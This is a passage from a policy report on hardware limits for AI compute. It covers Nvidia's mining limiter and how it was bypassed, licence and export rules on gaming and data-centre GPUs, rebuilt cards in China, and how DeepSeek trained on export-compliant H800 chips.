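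### Why the limit failed

Cryptography could not have prevented the release error, because a signature proves that a driver comes from Nvidia but not that the driver still contains the limit. Nvidia twice signed a driver that let the card run at full speed, by accident in March 2021 and deliberately in October 2022. An expiry date, or a card that refuses old drivers, can reduce the effect of such an error. Nvidia added something like the second safeguard, but only to cards it had not yet sold.

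Imperfect recognition of mining probably explains the partial bypass of August 2021. TechPowerUp described NBMiner as working around the limit, which suggests that its programmers changed their own software rather than Nvidia's code. Later bypasses may have worked differently. *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs* (Shilov, 2022) reports that one built-in unlocker needed administrator rights. Software that only disguised its own calculation would probably not need them, so this unlocker may have interfered with the running driver. Neither Tom's Hardware nor PC Gamer explained how NiceHash achieved full speed, so it is unclear how much of the final failure was due to poor recognition and how much to poor protection.

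There is little evidence that the stolen material helped miners bypass the limit. The timing of NiceHash's bypass, ten weeks after Nvidia discovered the theft, suggests a link, but miners had been finding partial ways around the limit for a year by then, and neither of those two reports connects NiceHash with the stolen files. The theft matters more for what it revealed about Nvidia's secrets. SemiAnalysis lists source code for data-centre and AI drivers among the leaked files. *Malware now using stolen NVIDIA code signing certificates* (Dissent, 2022) reports that criminals also used leaked certificates to make malware look like Nvidia's own software to Windows. A card checks its firmware with separate keys, and none of these reports mentions their theft.

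The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board counted eight to ten known members of Lapsus$, some of them juveniles, and received no evidence that the group had ties to a state (*Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups*, 2023). The group mostly used well-known tools and tricked employees into giving it access. The Board asked how companies that had failed to stop such a group could expect to stop a state. It also found that organisations with several layers of defence had resisted these attackers best. A regulator that depends on a chip maker's signing keys therefore has an interest in how well the firm protects its offices and staff accounts, as well as its chips.

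All these weaknesses mattered because so many people were looking for them. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted RTX 3060 at about $5 a day in March 2021. If removing the limit was worth half of that, a farm of 1,000 cards could gain about $900,000 a year. The makers of mining software could also spread the cost of their research over all their customers. The hobbyists behind vgpu_unlock could not expect comparable income.

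### The value of a year's delay

Nvidia wanted fewer miners to buy gaming cards, but there is little evidence on whether it succeeded. In January 2022 PC Gamer relayed interviews in which miners called the limit pointless and NiceHash said that it "did not discourage miners at all", though NiceHash had an interest in saying so. One of the miners bought LHR cards because more of them were available, and another because resellers had taken the cards without the limit. Buyers evidently preferred cards without the limit, which fits Shilov's judgement that the limit made LHR cards somewhat less appealing. Card prices had been falling since at least the beginning of 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, but mining profits had been falling too, and nobody has separated the effect of the limit from that of lower profits.

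The loss of computing power is easier to estimate. Consider an LHR card sold on 25 May 2021 whose owner adopted each bypass as soon as it appeared. The card mined Ethereum at 50% of full speed for 82 days, at 70% for the next 265 days, and at 100% for the 131 days that remained until Ethereum gave up mining. Its average speed was

(82 × 0.5 + 265 × 0.7 + 131 × 1.0) / 478 ≈ 0.75

of the unrestricted rate. The limit took almost a year to fall completely, but it cost this owner only about a quarter of the card's Ethereum mining, and less in money if a second currency used the spare capacity.

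Suppose a regulator applied a limit with the same history to AI training, and a developer began a run on the first day that would take 90 days at full speed. After 82 days at half speed, the developer would have done 41 days' worth of work. The remaining 49 days' worth would take 70 days at 70% speed, so the run would finish after 152 days, about two months late. A developer that used twice as many chips would lose no time but would have to pay for the extra chips.

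A two-month delay could help a government that only wants to slow a rival, or inspectors who are already looking for an illegal cluster, but not a government that wants to prevent the training run altogether. Nvidia was also lucky that its limiter had to hold only until Ethereum's developers ended mining, which they had long planned to do. It very nearly lasted that long. Demand for training AI models has no planned end, so a regulator would have to replace each broken version of a limit for as long as the rule remained in force.

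### From mining to AI workloads

Ethereum mining was very easy to recognise because the algorithm was public and every miner had to compute exactly the same function, or the network would reject the result. AI training has no such fixed function. It consists largely of multiplying matrices, as do many scientific simulations, and developers regularly change the design of their models and the precision of their arithmetic. A limiter might still recognise training from its repeated cycles of calculation and communication between chips. But it could hardly identify a forbidden purpose, because it monitors only operations and memory use, and, as Shavit observes, a harmful model and a useful one may differ only in code and data.

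However, the miners' simplest workaround, switching from Ethereum to Conflux, would be of little use to an AI developer. Miners still earned money after switching, but a developer who needs a particular model gains nothing by running a different calculation. The developer would have to disguise the training itself, which might slow it down. NBMiner's users found that a disguise can be good enough even if it recovers only 70% of the speed.

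Large training runs also differ from mining in how the chips work together. Each card in a mining farm guesses on its own, so a limit on one has no effect on the next. In most large training runs the chips exchange results at every step, and all of them wait for the slowest. Suppose that a detector had only a 0.1% chance of recognising the run on any one chip, and that these chances were independent. With 10,000 chips, the probability that it missed the run on all of them would be

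0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005.

A very weak detector could therefore slow the whole run if each chip's chance of being detected were independent. But the chips run almost identical code, so a disguise that worked on one would probably work on most of the others. Operators of large clusters also watch for slow chips and replace them.

The same arithmetic applies to false positives. If a detector wrongly slowed one chip in 10,000, a lawful run on 10,000 chips would have a 63% chance that at least one was slowed, again assuming errors are independent. Nvidia could accept some false positives on a gaming card because its owner would lose only a few frames per second. A regulator would need a much more accurate test, or a quick way for lawful users to have the limit lifted, and dishonest users would try to exploit that process too.

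The law could make bypasses harder to distribute. NiceHash announced its bypass on Twitter and offered it to the public, and miners who used it risked little. If a state had imposed the limit, a company with offices and bank accounts could not have advertised a bypass so openly, at least in that state.

A state would also have to decide who could switch the limit off. Nvidia ended LHR without needing anyone's permission once the limit no longer served its commercial purpose. Under a public rule, a chip maker with unsold stock would have a reason to remove the limit, and could do so unless the regulator had to approve each driver before the company signed it.

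## Consumer graphics cards used in data centres

Nvidia designs its GeForce cards for gamers, but they are fast enough for much AI work and have usually cost far less than its data-centre cards. To protect this price difference, Nvidia contractually forbids their use in data centres and leaves out or disables features that data-centre operators want. How well these measures work matters to governments, because American export rules also treat gaming cards more leniently than data-centre cards.

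### The clause in the driver licence

Nvidia put its ban on data centre use in the driver licence because buyers own their GeForce cards but only license the driver the cards need. An older GeForce licence, still on Nvidia's website, explicitly covers the use of the software and not the sale of the card.

The Register (2018) reported the new clause in the first days of January 2018. *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018) noted one exception, for blockchain applications, which mainly meant cryptocurrency mining. Nvidia said it had not built the cards for data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia updates GeForce EULA to prohibit data center use*. Many customers suspected that Nvidia wanted to sell them its similar but more expensive Tesla cards. Computing's *Nvidia licensing kills off Geforce for data centres* gave prices of £800 for a GTX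 1080 Ti and £10,000 for a Tesla V100.

Under Nvidia's current driver licence, dated 25 February 2025, GeForce software "is not licensed for datacenter deployment", with no exception for blockchains. The licence also forbids customers to offer commercial hosting with the driver or to bypass any technical limitation in it. A customer who breaks any of these terms automatically loses the licence and must stop using the driver.

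The clearest case of enforcement came within weeks of the change. On 21 December 2017 Sakura Internet, a large Japanese data-centre company, suspended new orders for one of its GPU servers after Nvidia sent it a written notice, according to an announcement that TechPowerUp reproduced. Sakura dated the new terms to 30 November. Sakura was an easy target because it advertised its servers publicly and presumably wanted to keep a good relationship with its supplier.

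The licence is harder to enforce against other users. Lambda Labs' *NVIDIA GeForce Datacenter Ban* pointed out that Nvidia had not defined "datacenter" and that the clause covered only drivers released after the change. New cards need new drivers, so the clause now covers them, but the current licence still doesn't define the term. Customers must give Nvidia information to verify their compliance if it asks, but Nvidia first has to suspect them. The licence describes automatic data collection only on Windows, and AI servers mostly run Linux.

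The driver doesn't seem to check where it is running either. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui et al., 2026) describes how a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing trained a language model on up to 96 GeForce RTX 5090 cards, in servers of eight. The paper reports that the method also works with Nvidia's unaltered driver, though communication between servers is slower.

Luo and colleagues also write that the licence has kept the RTX 5090 from becoming widely available for public rental. But for *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Knoop and Holtmann (2026) rented that card and two cheaper ones through Vast.ai, a marketplace where owners rent out their own GPUs. The clause probably deters large cloud companies, which risk losing their reputation and their supply contract, much more than small owners. It can do little to deter a Chinese workshop that buys its cards from middlemen, since Nvidia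 does not supply the workshop directly and so cannot cut it off, and the licence requires disputes to be arbitrated in California.

### Where each technical limit lies

Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card has 32 GB of memory. The professional RTX PRO 6000 uses the same GB202 chip but has 96 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-modified Nvidia RTX 5090 with massive 96GB of memory appears on Alibaba*. The chip can therefore handle more memory than the RTX 5090 has. The limit is set partly by the circuit board, which holds the memory chips, and partly by the firmware, which must support the larger amount. A workshop with the right equipment can replace the board, so the firmware is the more serious obstacle.

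The gaming card also lacks NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs. The RTX PRO 6000 has no NVLink either, which suggests that the chip lacks the necessary circuits. If so, software changes cannot enable NVLink.

Without NVLink, GPUs communicate over PCIe, the general-purpose connection between the parts of a computer. Nvidia disables direct PCIe transfers between its gaming cards, so data moving from one card to another has to go through the computer's main memory. The cards also can't exchange data directly with the network. Luo and colleagues found that the driver imposed both limits, which makes them the easiest to undo.

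Another limit affects the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices. On the RTX 5090, they run at half speed when they add up results in 32-bit precision, which is common in training. For 8-bit numbers, Luo and colleagues list a peak of 419 trillion operations per second, against about 1,008 trillion for the RTX PRO 6000. For 4-bit numbers, which are useful mainly for running finished models, the RTX 5090 reaches 83% of the RTX PRO 6000's speed, so the limit hardly affects that work. Luo and colleagues do not explain how Nvidia enforces the limit, but their altered drivers left it in place, so it may be set in the firmware or by fuses on the chip.

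*Computing* also mentioned in 2018 that Nvidia limited double-precision arithmetic on consumer cards. Scientific simulations often need double precision, but AI rarely does. The vGPU lock also matters little here, because a data centre can give each customer a whole card.

### Altered drivers and rebuilt cards

Luo and colleagues removed both limits on direct transfer by altering Nvidia's software. Two cards in the same server could then send data to each other simultaneously more than three times as fast as before. A group of 24 cards in three servers could exchange results more than twice as fast.

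The two alterations differ legally. The first changed a part of the driver that Nvidia publishes as source code. The licence allows customers to modify such parts, but also forbids them to bypass technical limitations. The second changed a part that Nvidia supplies only in compiled form, which the licence forbids anyone to modify. The group made this change anyway, but withheld the details because of the licence.

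*LLMQ* (2025) describes a lawful alternative. Its training software for four RTX 4090 cards keeps copies of the model's weights in the computer's main memory, where each card can fetch them again without involving the others. It also moves data while the processing cores work on the next part of the calculation. The driver's limit still applies, but it slows training less.

Rebuilding a card requires a factory or a skilled workshop. In October 2026 the Hong Kong site HKEPC published footage from a Chinese plant where workers removed the GPU and memory chips from new RTX 5090s and mounted them on boards for servers. The original coolers take up three or four slots in a computer, but the replacements are thin enough for many cards to fit in one server.

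Reports differ on how many cards are converted. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s* suggests that Chinese factories probably convert thousands of cards a day, but gives no source. *Вот куда уходят все (почти) GeForce RTX 5090* (2026), a more cautious Russian account of the same footage, mentions hundreds of cards and adds that they apparently kept their normal 32 GB of memory. The footage is good evidence of an assembly line, but it cannot show how many cards are converted across China.

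Workshops also add memory to some cards. In *Modders are upgrading Nvidia RTX 5080 cards to 32GB of VRAM*, Maruccia relays a Chinese repair technician's claim that RTX 5080s with double their normal memory were common by December 2025. The RTX 4090 with 48 GB, twice its normal amount, is better established. Tom's Hardware reports that this card needed altered firmware, and passes on a rumour that leaked firmware for the RTX 5090 has been circulating for months. Maruccia thinks the workshops probably use information stolen from Nvidia in 2022. Neither source explains how the firmware gets past the card's signature check. A leaked version that Nvidia had signed for internal use would pass it, as the driver that Nvidia accidentally released in March 2021 did.

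The least credible offer came from a Shenzhen manufacturer, which in September 2026 advertised an RTX 5090 with 96 GB of memory for $3,888. The advertised type of memory does not come in large enough chips, and the advertised speed does not match that type. The price is also suspiciously low, since an unmodified RTX 5090 cost at least $6,000 in the United States at the time.

There is little evidence on how reliable rebuilt cards are. Pravda.ru's *24 ГБ памяти превращаются в 48, не меняя ни один провод* describes GPU Lab, a workshop in Michigan that doubles the memory of a customer's own RTX 4090 for $1,699. The workshop tests each card under load for 48 hours and gives a 90-day warranty, which customers can pay to extend to a year. The seller's tests and warranty are little help in predicting how many cards will fail in their second year in a hot server, and this reporting includes no independent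 failure rates.

### How the cards compare

The H200 in the table below is a data-centre card with NVLink. Most of the specifications come from Luo and colleagues, and the purchase prices are from reports in the last four months of 2026.

| Card | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other cards, both directions | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, rebuilt for servers | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s at most, with an altered driver | Unknown; at least $7,199 before rebuilding |
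| RTX 4090, rebuilt with more memory | 48 GB | 0.9 TB/s | PCIe, through main memory | $1,699 plus the card |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 96 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | About $16,000 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | About $4.00 an hour to rent |

The H200's NVLink connection is about seven times as fast as the RTX 5090's PCIe connection at its maximum speed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a ratio of 28, but it seems to compare the speed of an older version of PCIe in one direction with the combined speed of NVLink in both directions.

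The gaming card still performs arithmetic cheaply. Luo and colleagues estimate that an hour on an RTX 5090 costs $0.31, which gives about 2.7 times as many operations per dollar as the H200. This comparison favours the gaming card, because they used their own cost of ownership for it and a market rental price for the H200. Cards have also become more expensive. If each RTX 5090 had cost the group $5,000 more, its hourly cost over five years would have been about $0.42, and it would have given about twice as many operations per dollar as the H200.

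### Which AI work the limits hinder

Running a trained model, known as inference, needs no communication between cards if the model fits on one card. Knoop and Holtmann tested four models with between 8 and 27 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). They concluded that consumer cards could replace cloud services for most work in small and medium-sized companies. The main exception was answering questions quickly from very long documents. They compared a $2,000 gaming card with an H100 at more than $25,000. At late-2026 prices, the saving would be much smaller.

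Memory determines which models fit. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 35 GB when each parameter is stored in 4 bits. That is slightly too much for an RTX 5090, but it fits on an RTX 4090 with 48 GB. To generate each token (a word or part of one), the card then has to read all of those parameters, so for a single user it can produce at most

900 GB/s ÷ 35 GB ≈ 26 tokens per second.

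An H200 could produce up to 137. Servers reduce this disadvantage by answering many users at once, because each reading of the parameters then serves all of them.

Processing a user's prompt depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth, because the card can work on all the prompt's tokens together. Chinese companies use gaming and workstation cards for this stage, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 聯合新聞網's *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口*. Some image work also depends mainly on arithmetic. In a video-editing test in *Inverting the Streaming-Diffusion Bottleneck* (2026), an RTX 5090 was 35% faster than an RTX 4090, close to its 34% advantage in arithmetic and far below its 78% advantage in memory bandwidth.

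Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model with a smaller amount of further training, is also practical on gaming cards if the model is small enough. Luo and colleagues did all their fine-tuning on the RTX 5090 cluster.

Training from scratch requires much more communication. After each step, the cards have to combine their corrections to the model. Luo and colleagues' model has about 2 billion parameters, so the corrections take up roughly 4 GB at two bytes each. In the usual method each card sends almost twice that amount. With the driver's network limit in place, 24 cards exchanged data at about 9 GB/s, so the exchange would take roughly

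2 × (23/24) × 4 GB ÷ 9 GB/s ≈ 0.9 seconds.

A whole step took about 13 seconds. Even without an altered driver, communication would have added only about 7% to a run of this size, and less if the cards could calculate and communicate at the same time.

The problem grows with the number of cards. When Luo and colleagues moved from 24 cards to 96, each step became shorter but the corrections did not shrink. The speed of each card fell by 19%, which they attribute partly to the larger share of time spent on synchronisation. Models too large for one card add a further difficulty. Developers often split each layer of such a model among several cards, which then have to exchange results many times in every step. Luo and colleagues avoided this method, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes it as extremely slow on consumer cards.

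The complete run took about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of Shavit's 10^25 FLOP. If each card ran as fast as it did in the group of 96, about 6,700 cards could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A determined buyer could obtain that many cards, but keeping them supplied with data would be much harder unless the developer used methods designed for slow connections, such as those for training over the internet.

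### The exemption for gaming cards

Since October 2023, American export rules have exempted chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, provided their performance stays below a ceiling. The exemption is meant to spare ordinary buyers and the shops that serve them. The RTX 5090 is above the ceiling and is not officially sold in China. Nvidia has made weaker versions for that market, such as the RTX 5090D.

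The exemption depends on the use the maker intends for a card, but the buyer decides how to use it. Nvidia's licence forbids data-centre use, which helps its case for an exemption because the company can plausibly claim not to market the cards for that purpose. A workshop in China can then turn an exempt card into a server card without exporting anything.

Chinese technology companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation GPUs for AI in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. Tom's Hardware says these cards comply with the export rules, but they include the RTX 5090, so the total probably includes cards that reached China unofficially. If all of them were RTX 5090s, their combined 16-bit performance would equal that of about 210,000 H100s. That is around 1% of Epoch AI's estimate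 of the world's stock of AI chips, but it is useful to companies that cannot buy enough other chips.

Demand is moving towards professional cards that are also open to Chinese buyers. *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (Reuters, in The Indian Express) describes orders for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards, mainly for inference. *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the card has as many cores as the RTX 5090 but 84 GB of memory. One of Reuters' sources expected Nvidia to deliver only 5% to 10% of the quantities ordered. Companies that can get this card for about $11,400 have little reason to risk a rebuilt one, so the shortage probably helps keep the workshops in business.

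The Chinese government also restricts this trade. In May 2026 it banned imports of the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had weakened to meet American export rules, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The supply of exempt cards therefore depends on Chinese industrial policy as well as on the American rules.

Exempt cards also fall outside newer forms of control. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access covers only chips and equipment in specified export categories, as National Law Review explains, so a foreign data centre with only exempt cards could apparently serve Chinese customers without a licence. Regulators would also find these cards harder to count, because many pass through shops and middlemen before reaching a server.

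Ending the exemption would sacrifice much of the narrow scope that Sastry and colleagues valued, since exporters would need licences for gaming cards that end up in millions of homes. But the exemption no longer protects gamers very well. The RTX 5090 has a list price of $1,999, but by October 2026 American buyers had to pay at least $7,199. Chinese demand is only one possible cause. According to 24tv.ua's *Слитое видео показывает, кто виноват в заоблачных ценах на видеокарты*, some reports claim that Nvidia has stopped making the card, which the company denies.

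A government could instead exempt only cards that lack a feature games do not need, such as a fast link between cards. Workshops could not add the link after the sale, because they cannot restore circuits that are missing from the chip. Memory capacity would be a weak criterion, because workshops can add memory. Exempting only cards without a fast link would not affect gamers and would still hinder large training runs, but it would do little to limit inference, which good gaming cards already handle well.

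## Export limits on chip performance, and the chips and software adapted to them

The ceiling for exempt gaming cards is one of several numerical limits in the American export rules. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips that fall just under them, and the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote software that made one of those chips good enough to train a leading model.

### The first test, October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security set the original limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it met two conditions: it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions, and its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, was 4,800 or more. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second reaches 4,800, as does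 one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gave it a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its NVLink connection runs at exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 scored about 15,800, with a 900 GB/s link. Both needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link slowed to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, which kept the H100's speed for AI arithmetic but again had a 400 GB/s link. Neither chip met the link condition, so Nvidia could sell both without a licence.

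The rule covered any chip that was "programmable to have" the faster link, so a software cap that customers could lift would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit.

A slower link between chips delays training only by making the chips wait for one another, and programmers can reduce that waiting. A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips the rule did not cover were nearly as capable of training AI models as those it did.

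### The second test, October 2023

The 2023 rule dropped the link condition. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS replaced it with a measure called performance density. BIS also redefined the speed measure, because companies had complained that they could calculate the old one in several ways. The new measure is total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

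MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The industry usually counts this as two operations, which explains the factor of 2. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Data sheets often quote a doubled speed for calculations that skip zeros, but BIS ignores this doubling.

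Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a piece of silicon that holds circuits. The area, measured in square millimetres, includes only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

A data-centre chip falls under the control if it meets any row of this table.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
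|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The version of the regulation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set the same limits. The main changes that Holland & Knight list in the November 2026 rule concern destinations, data centres and chip factories.

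Exporters needed a licence to ship upper-tier chips, and BIS would normally refuse one for China. The 2023 rule let them ship lower-tier chips after notifying BIS, provided the government raised no objection within 25 days. Gaming cards with a TPP below 4,800 were exempt, and those at or above that threshold qualified for the notification procedure.

BIS added limits on performance density to stop companies from buying many small chips that would together match a forbidden one. Suppose a designer divided an H100 into seven equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 2,260, less than half the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be the H100's 19.4, more than three times the upper limit. The designer would have to divide the H100 into ten to bring each chip's TPP below 1,600, where the density limits no longer apply. Ten small chips need more packaging than one large chip, and moving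 data between them takes more time and energy than moving it within a single die.

The measures depend on what chip makers report, because BIS takes MacTOPS from the highest value in the maker's own manual or brochure. A chip factory that relied on a dishonest customer's data sheet could produce a forbidden chip without knowing it. In January 2025 BIS therefore told factories and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip they handle is an upper-tier data-centre chip. An approved designer can rebut the presumption with a data sheet. Otherwise the factory or an approved packaging company must generally confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with about 80 billion in the H100. It can estimate the number from the die's area and the manufacturing process.

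### How each chip scores

The table applies both tests to eight Nvidia chips. It uses common estimates of die area and Nvidia's published specifications for the versions with the fastest links. The figures are rounded.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Link, both directions | Memory bandwidth | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Controlled | Controlled |
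| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s | Controlled | Controlled |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | 3.4 TB/s | Free | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | Free | Free |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 GB/s | 1.0 TB/s | Free | Controlled |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | 64 GB/s | 1.0 TB/s | Free | Exempt |
| RTX 5090D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 128 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s | Free | Exempt |

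The A800 and H800 failed the second test because Nvidia had reduced only their link speed, which no longer counted. Nvidia therefore needed a different design. Below a TPP of 2,400, an unrestricted chip must have a performance density under 3.2, so a chip just below that TPP needs a die of about 2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750 mm². From 2,400 upwards, the density must be under 1.6, which requires more than 1,500 mm². The lithography machines that print these chips can expose only about 858 mm² at once, so in practice an unrestricted chip with a single die must have a TPP just under 2,400 at most.

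The H20 is almost exactly that chip. Nvidia took the H100's 814 mm² die and disabled most of its arithmetic capacity, which left a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the limit. SemiAnalysis found in November 2023 that two smaller chips announced alongside it were also close to a limit. The L20 had a density of about 3.1 against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 had a TPP of 1,544 against a limit of 1,600.

The gaming cards needed smaller cuts. The RTX 4090 had passed the first test because it lacked a fast link, but its TPP was about 10% too high for the new exemption. Nvidia disabled about a ninth of its cores to make the RTX 4090D. For the RTX 5090D, Nvidia kept all the cores of the RTX 5090 but cut the peak speed of AI arithmetic by 29%, which lowered the TPP from about 6,700 to 4,750. A later version, the 5090D V2, also had a quarter less memory and memory bandwidth, although neither TPP nor performance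 density depends on memory.

### What the limits left out

The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but about 20% more memory bandwidth and the same 900 GB/s link. The 2023 test did not limit memory bandwidth or link speed. The 2022 test had a link condition, but it explicitly excluded connections to memory.

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text for a single user. With the 35 GB model used in the comparison of gaming cards, an H20 could produce at most 4,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 114 tokens per second, against 96 for an H100. The H20, though subject to strict export limits, could therefore answer one user faster than the H100, which those limits kept out of China.

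The H20's advantage shrinks when a server answers many users together. In 16-bit form, each parameter takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so serving B users at once takes about B operations for every byte the chip reads from memory. The H20 can perform 148 ÷ 4.0 = 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, and the H100 about 295. Once more than about 44 users share the chip, the H100 overtakes the H20, and with several hundred users it is up to 6.7 times as fast. The H20 does better again in long conversations, because the chip must read each user's stored context separately. The H20 was therefore good for some kinds of inference but poor for processing long prompts or training large models.

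BIS began to restrict memory in December 2024. Until then, the controls on AI hardware had concentrated on processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The new rule covered high-bandwidth memory (the stacked chips beside the processor in most AI accelerators) that transferred more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. But BIS exempted memory already packaged with a chip whose main function was processing. Chinese cloud companies could therefore still buy the memory as part of an H20, even though Chinese chip makers had to meet the new rule to buy it by itself.

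### How DeepSeek adapted to the H800

In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed about as well as leading American models of the time on many tests. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training it on 2,048 H800s. Selling the H800 to China was legal until BIS tightened the rule in late 2023. Writing software for the chip's slower link did not require a licence or remove any lock on the chip.

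DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts. Each token passes through eight of them, plus one more that all tokens share. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. This reduces the computation, but the experts sit on different GPUs, so the cluster has to send each token to the GPUs that hold its experts and collect the results.

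DeepSeek's servers each held eight H800 GPUs. NVLink connected the GPUs within a server and carried about 160 GB/s in practice, while InfiniBand, a separate network, carried 50 GB/s between servers. Nvidia had slowed only NVLink to satisfy the export rule. DeepSeek reduced the memory needed for training enough to avoid splitting layers among GPUs, which would have used NVLink heavily.

DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, when its eight experts could otherwise have been on eight different ones. Each token crossed InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink then passed it to the right GPUs inside. Since NVLink was a little over three times as fast as InfiniBand, a token could visit an average of 3.2 experts on each server without NVLink becoming the bottleneck.

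Communication between servers would still have taken about as long as the calculation. To overlap the two, DeepSeek used a schedule it called DualPipe. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. DualPipe paired the forward pass of one batch of data with the backward pass of another, so the GPU could calculate for one while sending data for the other. Without any overlap, the run might have taken nearly twice as long. To keep the data moving, DeepSeek reserved 20 of the 132 processor groups on each H800 for communication and programmed them partly with low-level instructions.

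DeepSeek did most of the matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which halved the data to move and doubled the H800's peak speed compared with 16-bit numbers. The chip kept too few digits when adding long series of 8-bit products, so DeepSeek moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 values. In trials on smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error from 16-bit training.

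This change also exposes a weakness in TPP, which counts two 8-bit operations as equal to one 16-bit operation. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 therefore has the same TPP at both. But if a developer finds a way to train with 8-bit numbers, each operation does nearly as much useful work as a 16-bit one, so the developer can get up to twice as much training from the chip with no change in its TPP.

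The main training run took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 per hour. That figure left out earlier research and failed experiments. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter in use for each token. The model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took roughly

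6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is about a third of the run that Shavit wanted inspectors to be able to detect.

DeepSeek acknowledged that some drawbacks remained. Communication occupied 20 processor groups on each chip that could otherwise have done arithmetic, so DeepSeek asked chip makers for separate hardware to handle it. Running the model efficiently also took a large installation, with a recommended minimum of 32 GPUs to process prompts and 320 to generate answers. No one has published a comparison with the same run on H100s, so the effect of the slower link on performance remains unknown. Some of the techniques would have saved money on any chip. In February 2025 DeepSeek published much of its communication software, which allowed other owners of restricted chips to use it without repeating the engineering.

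### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's account of one training run does not reveal how many chips the company owned. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Much of the rest, it estimated, were H20s. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but offered no public evidence. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s after the export limits took effect. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

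The figures for the V3 run are internally consistent. They imply that each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second, around 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, an ordinary rate for a well-run cluster. DeepSeek would not have needed hidden chips to complete the run as described. It may still have used other chips for earlier research, and a company can report one run truthfully while owning smuggled hardware. The case is therefore good evidence that software can compensate for slower links between chips, but it says little about how much computing power a Chinese laboratory needs in total.

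### From the H20 to the H200

The US government eventually restricted sales of the H20 to China by letter. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. The H20 still passed the published test, but BIS can require a particular company to get a licence by informing it directly.

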